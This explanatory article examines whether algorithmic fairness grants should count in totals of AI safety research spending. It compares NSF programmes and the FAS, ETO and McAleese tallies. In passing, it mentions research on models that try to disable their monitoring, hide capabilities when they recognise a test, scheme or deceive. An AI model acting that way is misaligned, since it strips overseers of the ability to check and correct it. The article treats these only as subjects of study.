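# Algorithmic fairness grants in totals of AI safety research spending

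## What a spending total counts, and why fairness grants are disputed

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Governments, foundations and companies fund it, and a spending total adds up grants to estimate how much money went to this research in a given place and period. Algorithmic fairness research studies when automated decisions treat people or groups unjustly and how to prevent it. Public money supports both kinds of work, so anyone compiling a total has to decide whether to include fairness grants.

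People disagree about whether a total of AI safety spending should include a public grant to reduce racial bias in risk scores, which hospitals and parole boards use to rank people by how likely they are to fall ill or reoffend. The funder's own labels don't settle the question. The *Artificial Intelligence Factsheet* (2023) from the US National Science Foundation, one of the largest non-defence federal funders of AI research, lists fairness and safety side by side among seven things the agency supports. A reader could take them as two separate subjects or as two names for overlapping work.

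### How a counter builds a total

To total AI safety research spending, an analyst chooses the funders and years, finds the AI grants among everything those funders paid for, reads titles and abstracts, applies a definition, and adds up the money. *Trust Issues*, an analysis of NSF grants by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, describes most of these steps in detail. It estimates the share of AI money that went to "trustworthy AI" rather than a total for AI safety, but the work is much the same. The analysts searched NSF's award database for grants from its computer science directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. They used nine search terms, including "machine learning" and "computer vision", and got about 1,000 grants a year. They preferred including too many grants to missing some, so many of the results had nothing to do with AI. They drew 100 grants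 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts of all 500, and either gave each grant a primary research direction, such as robustness, fairness or privacy, or set it aside as not about AI.

Deciding what to count takes judgement at almost every step, starting with the search. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature by searching databases for AI papers with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". An abstract on equitable risk prediction could contain none of these. They also excluded papers whose contribution applied only to one narrow domain, so a project on a single hospital's score might be left out on both grounds. Yet Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for a broad, plural idea of AI safety, so their search terms may be narrower than their own view.

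The total also depends on how analysts read each grant's abstract. An abstract gives the aims the applicant chose to include, and the Federation of American Scientists analysts concede that they may have missed aims described only in the full application. They did not count a project's promise to recruit researchers from underrepresented groups as fairness research, since recruitment doesn't change how a model behaves. A grant may pursue accuracy, fairness and a medical question at once, and analysts must then decide whether to count all, part or none of the money. For this reason, the analysts gave some grants secondary and tertiary directions, and they call the ranking of aims subjective.

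*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A model from a different family repeated the work on samples, and the comparison showed that the sorting is tolerable but far from exact. The two sortings agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count. Some of that 85% agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46, though a measure that handles lopsided categories better gave 0.79.

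Silva deliberately adopted a narrow definition of safety before any model processed the papers, and describes the definitions as the study's main design decision. Under that definition, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. The safety category contained 2,182 papers, while the ethics category included 1,778 papers mainly about fairness and discrimination. Counting those 1,778 as safety would increase the safety total by more than 80%, with no new research. That percentage should not be applied to grants, but reclassifying fairness grants as safety can also raise a spending total without any new spending.

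### The two definitions, and the other terms

The dispute over fairness grants is mostly about which of two definitions of AI safety research to use. The broad definition covers research to make AI systems work as intended without harmful side effects, including bias, so a project that stops a credit-scoring model from discriminating by race counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research papers, uses a definition of this kind. The narrow definition covers research to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of control. It includes a project that tests whether a model will try to disable its own monitoring, but not the credit-scoring project. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally built mostly on philanthropic grants, uses the narrow definition and explicitly excludes fairness.

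People do not always apply the definition of AI safety they say they accept. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the broad definition the "Safety Conception" and the narrow one the "Catastrophic Conception". They argue that many researchers would agree with the broad one if asked, but speak and act according to the narrow one. Someone adding up spending who asks experts for a definition and for a list of projects may therefore get answers that don't match.

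The risk score in the example comes from a narrow classifier, a model that assigns cases of one kind to a few fixed categories or risk scores. A program that reads loan applications and returns "approve" or "refuse" is another. Researchers test such programs with a fairness metric, a number that compares how a system treats different groups or similar individuals. Suppose the loan program approves 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 45 of 100 in another. The gap between the approval rates is 15 percentage points, and their ratio is 30/45, or about 0.67. Equal approval rates would give a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1.

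Bias mitigation means changing the data, the objective, the model or the decision rule to reduce an unfair difference in treatment or outcome. The lender might, for instance, remove from its training data past refusals that reflected a loan officer's prejudice. But arithmetic alone can't determine whether the 15-point gap is unfair. Someone has to decide whether the lender owes both groups equal approval rates or owes equal chances to applicants who would repay equally well, and then write that decision down as a test the program can pass or fail. This is value specification, which means stating what a system ought to do in a form it can be trained or tested on. The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in dividing the alignment of AI with human values into a normative question (which values?)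 and a technical one (how to formalise them?), and takes distributive justice as one of the values to formalise.

In preference learning, developers instead infer what people want from their choices between options, then use the result to steer a system. With a chatbot, people pick the better of two answers, and the developer uses many such picks to train the chatbot to give the kind of answers people prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this is appealing for complex language tasks because people find it easier to judge outputs than to produce good ones.

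A general agent is an AI system that pursues many kinds of task by taking actions over many steps, such as an assistant that can both book a trip and repair a company's software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and the systems they connect to. Control means keeping an agent's actions within the authority it has been given. For example, an assistant with permission only to read a mailbox should not be able to send mail from it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence, also separates general systems from single-purpose ones. It covers models that perform a wide range of tasks and not systems limited to one function, according to CADE's news summary, *Second International AI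 Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

### The two positions

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give their purposes to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure the purpose is the one they really want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) starts from this warning. Because the warning concerns both a wrong purpose and a machine that nobody can stop, it could be quoted both by people who count fairness grants as safety spending and by people who don't.

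The case for counting fairness grants begins with their purpose. A biased risk score is already optimizing for something its owners would reject if they saw it clearly, so researchers who repair it are doing value specification on a live system. Gabriel and Ghazavi call such cases "social value misalignment", and their examples include language software that tied occupations to gender stereotypes and facial analysis that performed poorly for women and non-white people. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, likewise treat breaches of fairness norms as value misalignment. Specification is also an established part of safety research, and Casper and Mindermann devote a section of their priorities to defining a system's purpose. The methods overlap too, because preference learning, which trains today's language models, turns people's judgements into a target,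 and somebody must decide whose judgements to include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that they learned from text containing both. Counting the research on bombs but not the research on bias would divide one technical problem by the size of the harm. Fairness researchers can also check their results, since the systems and the people they affect exist now.

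Opponents of counting fairness grants argue that the work doesn't address severe risks. A loan classifier returns a score. It makes no plans, it can't tell that someone is testing it, and a clerk can overrule it. Severe risks come from systems without those limits, which is why Casper and Mindermann's urgent priorities include evaluations that still work on a model able to recognise a test and hide what it can do. Comparing approval rates doesn't help with that, and an agent could do perfectly on every fairness metric and still exceed its authority. Gabriel and Ghazavi, who also pay close attention to bias, accept that intelligence and a wider scope for action create new problems of alignment and control. Opponents also point out that people consult a spending total to see how much effort goes into preventing outcomes such as loss of control, after which regaining control may be expensive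 or impossible, as ASIS International reports in its account of the 2026 safety report. By Silva's count, eight leading conferences accepted 318 papers on AI ethics of all kinds in 2020 and 34 on safety. Including the larger category would make the total look reassuring even for years in which hardly anyone studied these dangers.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the dispute arises because people conflate three claims: that fairness research is valuable, that it shares methods with alignment research, and that it reduces risks from advanced agents. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone can accept any one of them without accepting the others.

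Under the narrow definition, whether a grant counts depends on which risks the research reduces, not on how valuable it is. Vaccine research is valuable, for example, but nobody counts it. Someone compiling a total can therefore accept that a biased risk score harms Black patients and still leave the fairness grant out. Silva argues that safety is out of reach while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field organised around the broad definition would prevent more harm. These may be good reasons to adopt a different definition, but they don't change what the narrow one covers.

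Shared methods bear indirectly on the narrow total, but the evidence for them is patchier than either side's slogans suggest. The word "alignment" in an abstract is weak evidence, since "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares 3,555 papers from safety and ethics and finds common ground in transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, which are shared worries more than shared techniques. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics, but people who never write together can still use the same tools. Silva's figures are more direct evidence. Most papers in both fields rely on automated metrics (94% in safety, 69% in ethics), while 38%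 of safety papers examine the inner workings of models and only 2% of ethics papers do. The ethics group also includes privacy, copyright and many other topics, so the gap for fairness alone could be smaller. Still, anyone counting grants has to check each one for shared methods and can't assume them from the name of the field.

A fairness grant would fall squarely within the narrow definition if fairness research reduces risks from advanced agents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this claim requires future systems to be similar enough to present ones for lessons to carry over. They think the plausibility of this premise varies from case to case. Most technical safety research relies on the same premise, because researchers experiment on existing models. In Silva's narrow count, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training make up 72%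 of safety papers, while control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together account for 28 of 2,182 papers. Anyone who counts the 72% on the basis of that premise should consider the risk-score grant on the same terms. However, an agent built on a language model resembles the models in those papers much more closely than it resembles a hospital's risk score.

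So anyone totaling safety spending would want to know what a project will produce. It might be a corrected score for one hospital, or a method, also usable on language models, for detecting that a system optimizes for the wrong quantity. Abstracts seldom make this clear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers can report similar experiments while only one relates its contribution to future systems. In practice, they say, the researchers who state that connection are the ones who already hold the catastrophic view. Selecting grants whose abstracts mention advanced AI therefore sorts them partly by what the applicants believe.

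## Three published counts and their rules for fairness research

At least three published counts cover areas that include fairness research, and their compilers each treated it differently. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gave it its own line. Stephen McAleese left it out of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. ETO included some of it and excluded the rest, and counted papers instead of money. The three results are hard to compare directly, but a reader can apply each set of rules to the same budget to see how much the choice matters.

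### A separate line for fairness in NSF's computing grants

The FAS analysts estimated that about 2% of the AI grant money from NSF's computer science directorate went to work mainly on fairness. Interpretability research, which studies why a model gives the outputs it does, also got about 2%. Robustness research, which aims to keep a model reliable when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile, got about 6%. Together with privacy, these four areas usually received 10% to 15% of the money each year. The rest went to making AI systems more capable or to applying existing techniques in other fields, such as climatology.

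The analysts defined fairness fairly narrowly, as work that makes models themselves less biased, such as a project on "training out" racial or gender bias. Their example for interpretability is a project to find out which features of a résumé raise its score in a ranking algorithm. That project might well reveal that the algorithm marks down women's colleges, which is a fairness finding, but its funding would still count under interpretability if interpretability was the main aim. When the analysts also counted grants with a secondary or tertiary aim in one of the four directions, the trustworthy share rose to about 18%. That figure combines all four directions, so it doesn't show how much fairness work grants with other main aims include.

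The analysts call the robustness category "robustness/safety" and count fairness separately. A hasty reader could therefore take the share spent on safety to be either 6%, the figure for that category, or 10 to 15%, the figure for all trustworthy AI research. The analysts did not intend either figure to measure AI safety.

### A total that leaves fairness out

McAleese's overview, updated in January 2025, uses the narrow definition and excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labour market.

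McAleese applies this definition mostly by choosing which funders to count. He adds up grants from philanthropic funds known for AI safety work, such as Open Philanthropy (about $46 million in 2023) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (about $30 million). For four AI companies, he guesses the size of each safety team, multiplies by a typical salary, doubles the result to cover other costs, and gets about $32 million a year. This is much quicker than reading 500 abstracts, but it makes his boundary only as precise as the funders' own idea of safety. An NSF grant for a more robust image classifier won't appear unless it came through a programme he includes, even if the research might help make advanced systems safer.

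His figure for universities matters most for public grants and is also the least certain. He estimates $11 million for 2023, made up of $10 million for one year of an NSF safety programme and $1 million as a conservative guess for all other academic work. His model gave a range from $220,000, counting only academics within effective altruism (the philanthropic movement behind most of the funds he tallies), to $64 million, counting others too. He says he wants to count only academic research that those funds don't pay for, but Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the NSF programme's $20 million over two years, so by his own rule the $11 million is a little high.

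### A count of papers that divides fairness in two

ETO's broad definition depends on what a system is meant to do, so ETO has to decide what the makers of a biased system intended. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, it assumes they didn't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. In its credit-scoring example, it assumes that designers don't mean to discriminate illegally by race, so illegal bias counts as a malfunction and research on fixing it counts as safety research. The assumption helps less when a gap in approval rates is legal and reasonable people disagree about it.

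Besides undesired bias, the definition covers work that implements a specific, defined notion of fairness, but not theoretical or normative argument about what fairness is. In the earlier lender example, a paper arguing that the lender owes both groups equal approval rates would not count, but one that assumes that standard and trains the loan model to meet it would.

ETO counts building a chosen standard into a system but not choosing the standard, which matters for the claim that fairness research is value specification. Many grants pay for both, so anyone applying ETO's rule to grants has to guess how to split the money or classify each grant by its main aim.

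The rules diverge on more than fairness. The table applies them to five invented projects.

| Project | FAS: trustworthy AI | ETO: AI safety | McAleese: AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove racial bias from a loan model | Yes, as fairness | Yes | No |
| Argue over which approval rates a lender owes | Probably not | No | No |
| Train a model without exposing private records | Yes, as privacy | Usually not | No |
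| Use machine learning to find discrimination in housing advertisements | No, as an application | No | No |
| Keep an image classifier reliable on unfamiliar photographs | Yes, as robustness | Yes | Only through a funder or programme he includes |

Two counts can also be about the same size but contain different research. *Who cares about trust?*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), describes 18 clusters of work on trustworthy AI with 29,858 articles over five years, while ETO's five-year count of safety articles was about 30,000. Privacy protection is prominent in the trustworthy AI clusters, but ETO excludes most of it from its safety count.

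The latest figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory cover articles in English from 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles and authors at Chinese organisations to 6,772. The American articles make up 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation using the Observatory's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so roughly 3% of AI research is safety research under this broad definition. The share is about 4.5% for the United States and 1.5% for China.

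The difference from the earlier edition probably reflects a change in the data rather than a trend. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000 articles, or 2% of AI research, and the American share at 30%, which would be about 13,500 articles. It seems unlikely that American output shrank when the window moved forward a year, since it grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024 in the newer data. The Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information about authors' affiliations.

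The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) breaks these figures down by country and organisation but gives no separate figure for bias, so a reader can't subtract fairness from the 56,000. The amount is probably not trivial, because an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, named algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters. The count is rough in any case. Staff labelled some articles by hand, built simple rules from keywords and other clues, kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time, and used them to train a classifier, which ETO warns produces false positives.

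A share of papers also can't be converted into a share of money, because a philosopher's paper and a paper that needed a month on a computing cluster each count once. Multiplying a public AI budget by 3% would therefore give a dollar figure that doesn't measure spending.

### What the fairness rule does to a budget

The FAS shares can be converted into dollars using the FAS analysts' estimate that NSF as a whole spends nearly $800 million a year on AI research. The sums below are only illustrative, because the shares describe one directorate and others may spend more or less of their AI money on fairness.

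| Research direction | Share of AI grant money | On $800 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | about 6% | $48 million |
| Interpretability | about 2% | $16 million |
| Fairness | about 2% | $16 million |
| Privacy, in 2022 | about 5 to 6% | $40 to 48 million |
| All four, in most years | 10 to 15% | $80 to 120 million |

An analyst who counts the whole trustworthy group as safety spending but then excludes fairness would remove $16 million, which is 13% of a $120 million total or 20% of an $80 million total. That reduction is noticeable, but it wouldn't change anyone's view of whether the country spends a lot or a little.

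If the analyst instead adds the same $16 million to McAleese's $11 million for academic research, the total becomes $27 million, almost two and a half times as large. Because the effect depends on the starting total, people who call fairness grants negligible and people who say they outweigh the other spending may both be right about the totals they use.

In the second sum, an analyst who adds fairness because the research makes present systems work as intended has no obvious reason to leave out robustness and interpretability grants, which do the same. Adding fairness alone to a narrow total gives a figure that fits neither the narrow definition nor the broad one. Including the other grants would add another $64 million, which happens to be the top of McAleese's range for academic work. The broad total would then be about eight times his $11 million, and fairness would account for only a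 fifth of the increase.

By 2022, the decision to count privacy research also affected this budget's total more than the decision to count fairness research, though few people argue about whether privacy grants are safety spending. An analyst who follows ETO in excluding most privacy research would remove as much as $40 to 48 million from the 2022 total, up to three times the amount for fairness research.

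### How much weight 2% can bear

The 2% estimate is based on a handful of grants. If 10 of the 500 sampled abstracts were about fairness, the standard error of that share would be √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 0.6 percentage points. Adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly for a share so close to zero, so statisticians often use the Wilson interval, which stays above zero and extends further on the upper side. Here the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. On the illustrative budget, fairness funding could then be anywhere from $9 million to $29 million. Removing it from a fixed total of $100 million could cut that total by 9% to 29%.

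The real uncertainty is larger than this. The sample behind the AI shares is smaller than 500, because the analysts set aside grants that weren't about AI. If 300 AI grants remained, 2% would be six grants, and the interval would widen to between 0.9% and 4.3%. The 2% is also a share of money, so including or missing one large grant can shift it more than several small ones.

The FAS analysts saw no clear trend in fairness funding over the five years. But with 100 abstracts a year, a 2% share is two grants, with a confidence interval from about 0.6% to 7%. The share could have doubled or halved during the period without showing up in the sample. Their finding that privacy's share rose from under 1% to around 5 or 6% is easier to believe because the change was much bigger.

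None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in sorting. The category has only ten grants, so moving three of them to interpretability would lower the 2% to 1.4%. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but would not correct sorting mistakes. Having a second reader sort the same abstracts independently would at least show how large the problem is.

### A newer tally that includes public money

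The FAS sample stops in 2022, before governments began to fund AI safety institutes. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* covers the later years, with data up to June 2026. It is a table of 323 documented events in the field, including about $764 million in grants. Government funding overtakes philanthropy in the table around 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million. NSF accounts for $20 million, the same amount as the two-year safety programme in McAleese's overview.

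The compiler looked for notable grants and recorded them, whereas the FAS analysts sorted a sample of everything one directorate funded. The research directions listed in the *Genealogy* range from interpretability to governance but don't include fairness. A bias grant from NSF's ordinary budget would have little chance of being included, whichever definition the compiler used.

The two methods can give very different figures, as they do for interpretability. The *Genealogy* finds roughly $1 million in grants for it, while applying the FAS share to the illustrative budget would give about $16 million a year from a single agency. Some of that gap must come from different definitions, since the FAS category includes explanations of any model, however narrow. But the *Genealogy* also seems to omit some grants or classify them elsewhere, because McAleese lists one Open Philanthropy grant of $2.6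 million for interpretability research in November 2023. The *Genealogy* is therefore useful for seeing which governments have entered the field, but it can't provide newer shares to replace those from FAS.

### The case for a broad definition

These counts differ mainly because their compilers define AI safety differently. Semafor noted in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* that some people in the field criticised widening the term to include bias, while others welcomed it.

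Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defend the wide use of the term "AI safety" with a survey of published research. They found 2,666 papers through searches and another 117 by following citations from influential work, then screened these down to 383. They sorted the remaining papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers in data. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that it is wrong to describe the field as a project about extinction.

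The survey is good evidence against that narrow picture, but weaker evidence about fairness. None of its eight risk types is fairness, and the discussion mentions bias as one concern among several. This isn't surprising, since the search terms were "safe", "robust" and "align". Adding "fair" and "bias" might have produced a ninth group, and dropping "robust" might have shrunk the largest. The count can't settle how to define AI safety if the search terms already depended on a definition.

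Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also argue on practical grounds that if people equate safety with existential risk, researchers who doubt that risk may stay away, the public may overlook ordinary failures, and sceptics may resist safety measures they would otherwise accept. These are sensible reasons to run a broad conference or research programme, but they don't apply as easily to a spending total, because a total doesn't recruit researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh hope that a broader view will bring in more funding, but a broader total could reduce funding if legislators see the larger number and conclude that the field already has enough.

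Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what unites the research that everyone already calls safety, and whether using it would help reduce harm from AI.

On the first purpose, they point out that work on robustness, interpretability and training from human preferences concerns present systems as much as future ones. A definition tied to future catastrophe, applied strictly, would exclude much of it. Several papers in Silva's survey report that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers study faults in safety techniques, but their authors framed and published them as ethics. A definition that excludes bias could therefore count money spent on building a toxicity filter as safety spending but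 leave out money spent on studying which users the filter harms.

On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers and funders will do better if they rank projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent than if they first exclude everything that isn't catastrophic. To the objection that catastrophic risks would then get less attention, they reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, which they think is the only case in which it should.

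The reply works only if people can compare the harms reasonably well. Fairness researchers can measure how many patients a biased score passed over, but nobody can measure a loss of control that hasn't happened. A funder who prefers measurable results could therefore underfund research on loss of control without judging it less important. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that work on existing systems has the advantage of being easier to do and assess.

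If the best concept depends on its purpose, a spending total may need a different concept, a conclusion that Harding and Kirk-Giannini's method allows but that they don't draw. A total that includes research on loan models is less useful to a reader who wants to know how much money goes to preventing loss of control. The broad concept could still be right for deciding whom to invite to a policy discussion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini might answer that published totals also influence priorities. This is true, but a total that lists each kind of research separately would have much less of that effect than a single number.

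Even their broad definition excludes some fairness research. It leaves out normative work that isn't about reducing harm, such as research on legitimate power or on justice for people whom a system has already wronged. It also often excludes research that questions whether an outcome is harmful, or whether anyone can measure it. ETO's definition is similar, so anyone counting fairness grants under either one should still expect to exclude some.

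### The case for a narrow definition

One argument for the narrow definition is that powerful institutions already use it. According to Silva, the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish converge on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination. Exceptions include NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use. An analyst can reasonably adopt a common definition because readers will recognise it, but its use by these companies is little evidence that they drew the line well.

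McAleese gives a different reason. He thinks research on risks from advanced AI is more neglected than other safety research and more important in the long term. This explains why someone would want a separate figure for it, since it is hard to tell whether work is neglected when its funding is counted together with other funding.

But neglect is a poor basis for defining safety research. A count should be used to measure whether a field is neglected, and the answer can change while the research stays the same. A project on agents that evade monitoring would still be safety research if funding for it rose tenfold. The available figures also don't establish that fairness gets more money than safety. McAleese's 2023 safety estimates for philanthropy, companies and universities add up to more than $100 million, compared with an illustrative $16 million for fairness at NSF. That comparison is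 lopsided because it sets many funders against one agency, and none of these counts includes a total for what companies and foundations spend on fairness.

Silva found that safety, narrowly defined, overtook AI ethics of all kinds in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. The claim that safety research is neglected holds up much better for particular topics within safety. Silva found 14 papers on scheming and deception in six years, and two on control.

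## The US National Science Foundation's fairness programme beside its safety programme

NSF has run separate grant programmes for fairness in AI and AI safety, so an analyst can compare what the agency wanted from each. NSF announced three cohorts of awards between 2020 and 2022 under Fairness in AI, a partnership with Amazon. It took proposals in 2023 and 2024 under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a partnership with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Each programme had a planned budget of about $20 million.

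The separate programmes are limited evidence that NSF considers fairness and safety to be separate subjects, because its partners had their own reasons for funding them. Amazon launched the fairness programme with a statement about keeping its customers' trust, and Open Philanthropy listed its contribution to the safety programme under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF's calls for proposals are better evidence, because NSF had to tell applicants what would qualify.

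### What NSF asked applicants to show

In 2021 NSF invited fairness proposals on topics including correcting bias in data and algorithms, explaining a model's decisions, studying what makes people trust an algorithm, and proving that some definitions of fairness contradict each other. Researchers could also propose algorithms that adjust when the people a system serves differ from the people in its training data.

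NSF treated the choice of a fairness metric as an open problem. It told applicants that different metrics can lead to different conclusions, and that choosing one requires input from policymakers, business leaders, the justice system and others outside computing. The 2021 topics also included "fairness objectives" and "participatory design" (designing a system with the people it affects), which were not in the first call in 2019. So by the last round, NSF was openly inviting research on value specification.

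The fairness programme's requirements for evidence were fairly loose. Every team had to plan to test its ideas in a real system, for example through a pilot, and name the measures it would use to judge the results. NSF didn't prescribe a metric or say how small a gap between groups would count as success. A team could meet the requirement by choosing the gap in approval rates as its measure and proposing to show that its method narrowed that gap.

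NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set a much stricter standard. Applicants had to define safety for the whole system in plain English, justify that definition, list the conditions under which it would hold, and supply a technique for checking how far the system met it. They then had to validate the technique through rigorous simulation, prototyping and integration with a real system. A team working on a delivery drone might promise that the drone would stay at least two metres from people in winds up to a stated speed, give an error bound for that promise, and test it. NSF returned proposals for projects above $800,000 if they had no plan for experiments on an actual system.

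NSF also ruled out more in the safety programme. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers and projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. In the fairness programme, it asked only that fairness drive the project and that the work include some new computing, and it pointed researchers working on differential privacy to another programme.

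### Could a bias project have won safety money?

The safety call leaves more room for fairness research than its title suggests. NSF named criminal justice and finance among the fields where learning systems need to be safe, and parole scores and loan models are standard subjects of fairness research. NSF also wanted researchers to prevent "silent failures", in which nothing crashes and nobody notices a problem. One of its examples was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives".

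A parole score could fail in this way. Suppose the board wants to know who will commit another crime, but the developers train the score to predict arrests. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, even a score that predicts arrests very well will rate members of that group as more dangerous than they are.

A team could have proposed to repair that score under the safety programme. It might have promised to keep the gap between two groups' error rates below three percentage points when the score was used in a new county, stated its assumptions about the county, and tested whether the limit held. A plan to make the score more accurate for everyone, in the hope that the gap would shrink, would probably have been out of scope. Even the first proposal might have been ruled out, because NSF's open-ended list of examples of safety included robustness, reliability and resilience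 to rare events, but not fairness.

A federal plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan: 2019 Update*, covers ethical, legal and societal implications under Strategy 3 and safety under Strategy 4, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems". NSF tied its 2021 fairness call to Strategy 3, which an analyst could cite as an official reason to leave fairness grants out of a safety total.

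This is a weak reason, though. The plan's Strategy 4 also covers explainability, which NSF requested in its fairness call. NSF introduced its first fairness call, in 2019, without mentioning any federal plan. The 2021 call's reference to Strategy 3 places the programme in a federal outline, but an analyst can't use it to determine what any of the grants produced.

The first round of safety awards also included work on fairness. NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million. In one, researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign planned algorithms to verify and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences. NSF expected the work to prevent bias and discrimination as well as to align AI with human values. An analyst who excludes every grant that mentions bias would leave out this project, even though NSF funded it as safety research.

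The same 11 projects fit the narrow definition poorly. Only two concern generative AI: the UCLA and Illinois project, and one at Harvard on keeping systems like ChatGPT to their intended behaviour in the near and long term. Most of the others deal with robots, self-driving cars, power grids or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. McAleese nevertheless counted a full year of the programme in his narrow total.

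He could defend that choice by arguing that the methods may carry over to advanced systems. NSF asked safety applicants for methods that go beyond one problem and apply to state-of-the-art learning systems. It also asked fairness applicants for fundamental computer science, but didn't explicitly require that it apply to the most advanced models. This difference justifies a higher starting estimate for the safety awards, but not counting all of them while rejecting every fairness award unread.

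### What the 34 fairness awards were for

NSF made 10 fairness awards in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 13 in 2022. The table sorts them by main stated aim. The evidence for sorting them improves with each cohort because the sources give more detail. Amazon Science's *The 10 fairness-in-AI projects funded by the National Science Foundation* gives titles for 2020, NSF (2021) has a sentence on each project, and Amazon Science's announcement of the 13 newest projects has full descriptions for 2022.

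| Main stated aim | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure or correct bias in a model or decision rule | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 |
| Make a technology work for people it serves badly, or easier to use | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Build people's values or preferences into a system | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Explain a model or its scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Use AI to study or reduce inequality elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
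| Keep a system fair when the data change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Another reader would classify some of these awards differently. The University of Minnesota's award on "human-algorithm collaborations" is in the values row partly because NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* mentions first-round projects that bring human perspectives into algorithms. Several projects have more than one aim. University of Pittsburgh researchers, for example, wanted to reduce geographic bias in crop and flood maps, and they blamed much of that bias on data that vary from place to place. Counting secondary aims would raise the total in the last row from one award to three or four.

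Still, about 60% of the awards went mainly to measuring or correcting bias. Most of this work starts from a fairness standard someone else has chosen. A typical project, at the University of Iowa, aims to train models that stay fair whatever cut-off score a lender or employer later uses. It could produce a better training method, but it wouldn't establish what a lender owes its applicants.

The foster-care award to the University at Buffalo is much closer to value specification. The team planned software to recommend services, such as vocational training, for young people in care. According to the abstract on Grantome, a website that republishes grant records, the method would balance fair distribution against each young person's chances of doing well, using several views of fairness. A council of people who have experienced foster care would help develop the model. The university says foster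 youth and caseworkers would contribute at every step.

Harvard's 2022 award is more theoretical. Its researchers objected that the usual fairness metrics can reduce the welfare of the groups they are meant to protect. They proposed to start from people's preferences, written as utility functions (which assign a number to how much a person values each outcome), and to apply the results to software that informs refugee resettlement. Under ETO's rule, the software would count but the theory wouldn't, so an analyst would have to split the grant.

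The University of Texas at Dallas won the award in the last row, for research on keeping models fair as data shifts. Its researchers gave the example of loan models during the COVID-19 pandemic, when applicants' jobs and incomes changed so fast that past data became a poor guide. In the safety programme, a University of Wisconsin–Madison team worked on a closely related problem, detecting inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. The two projects have different aims, but an analyst who counts Wisconsin's as safety research because of its method has good reason to look closely at the Dallas project.

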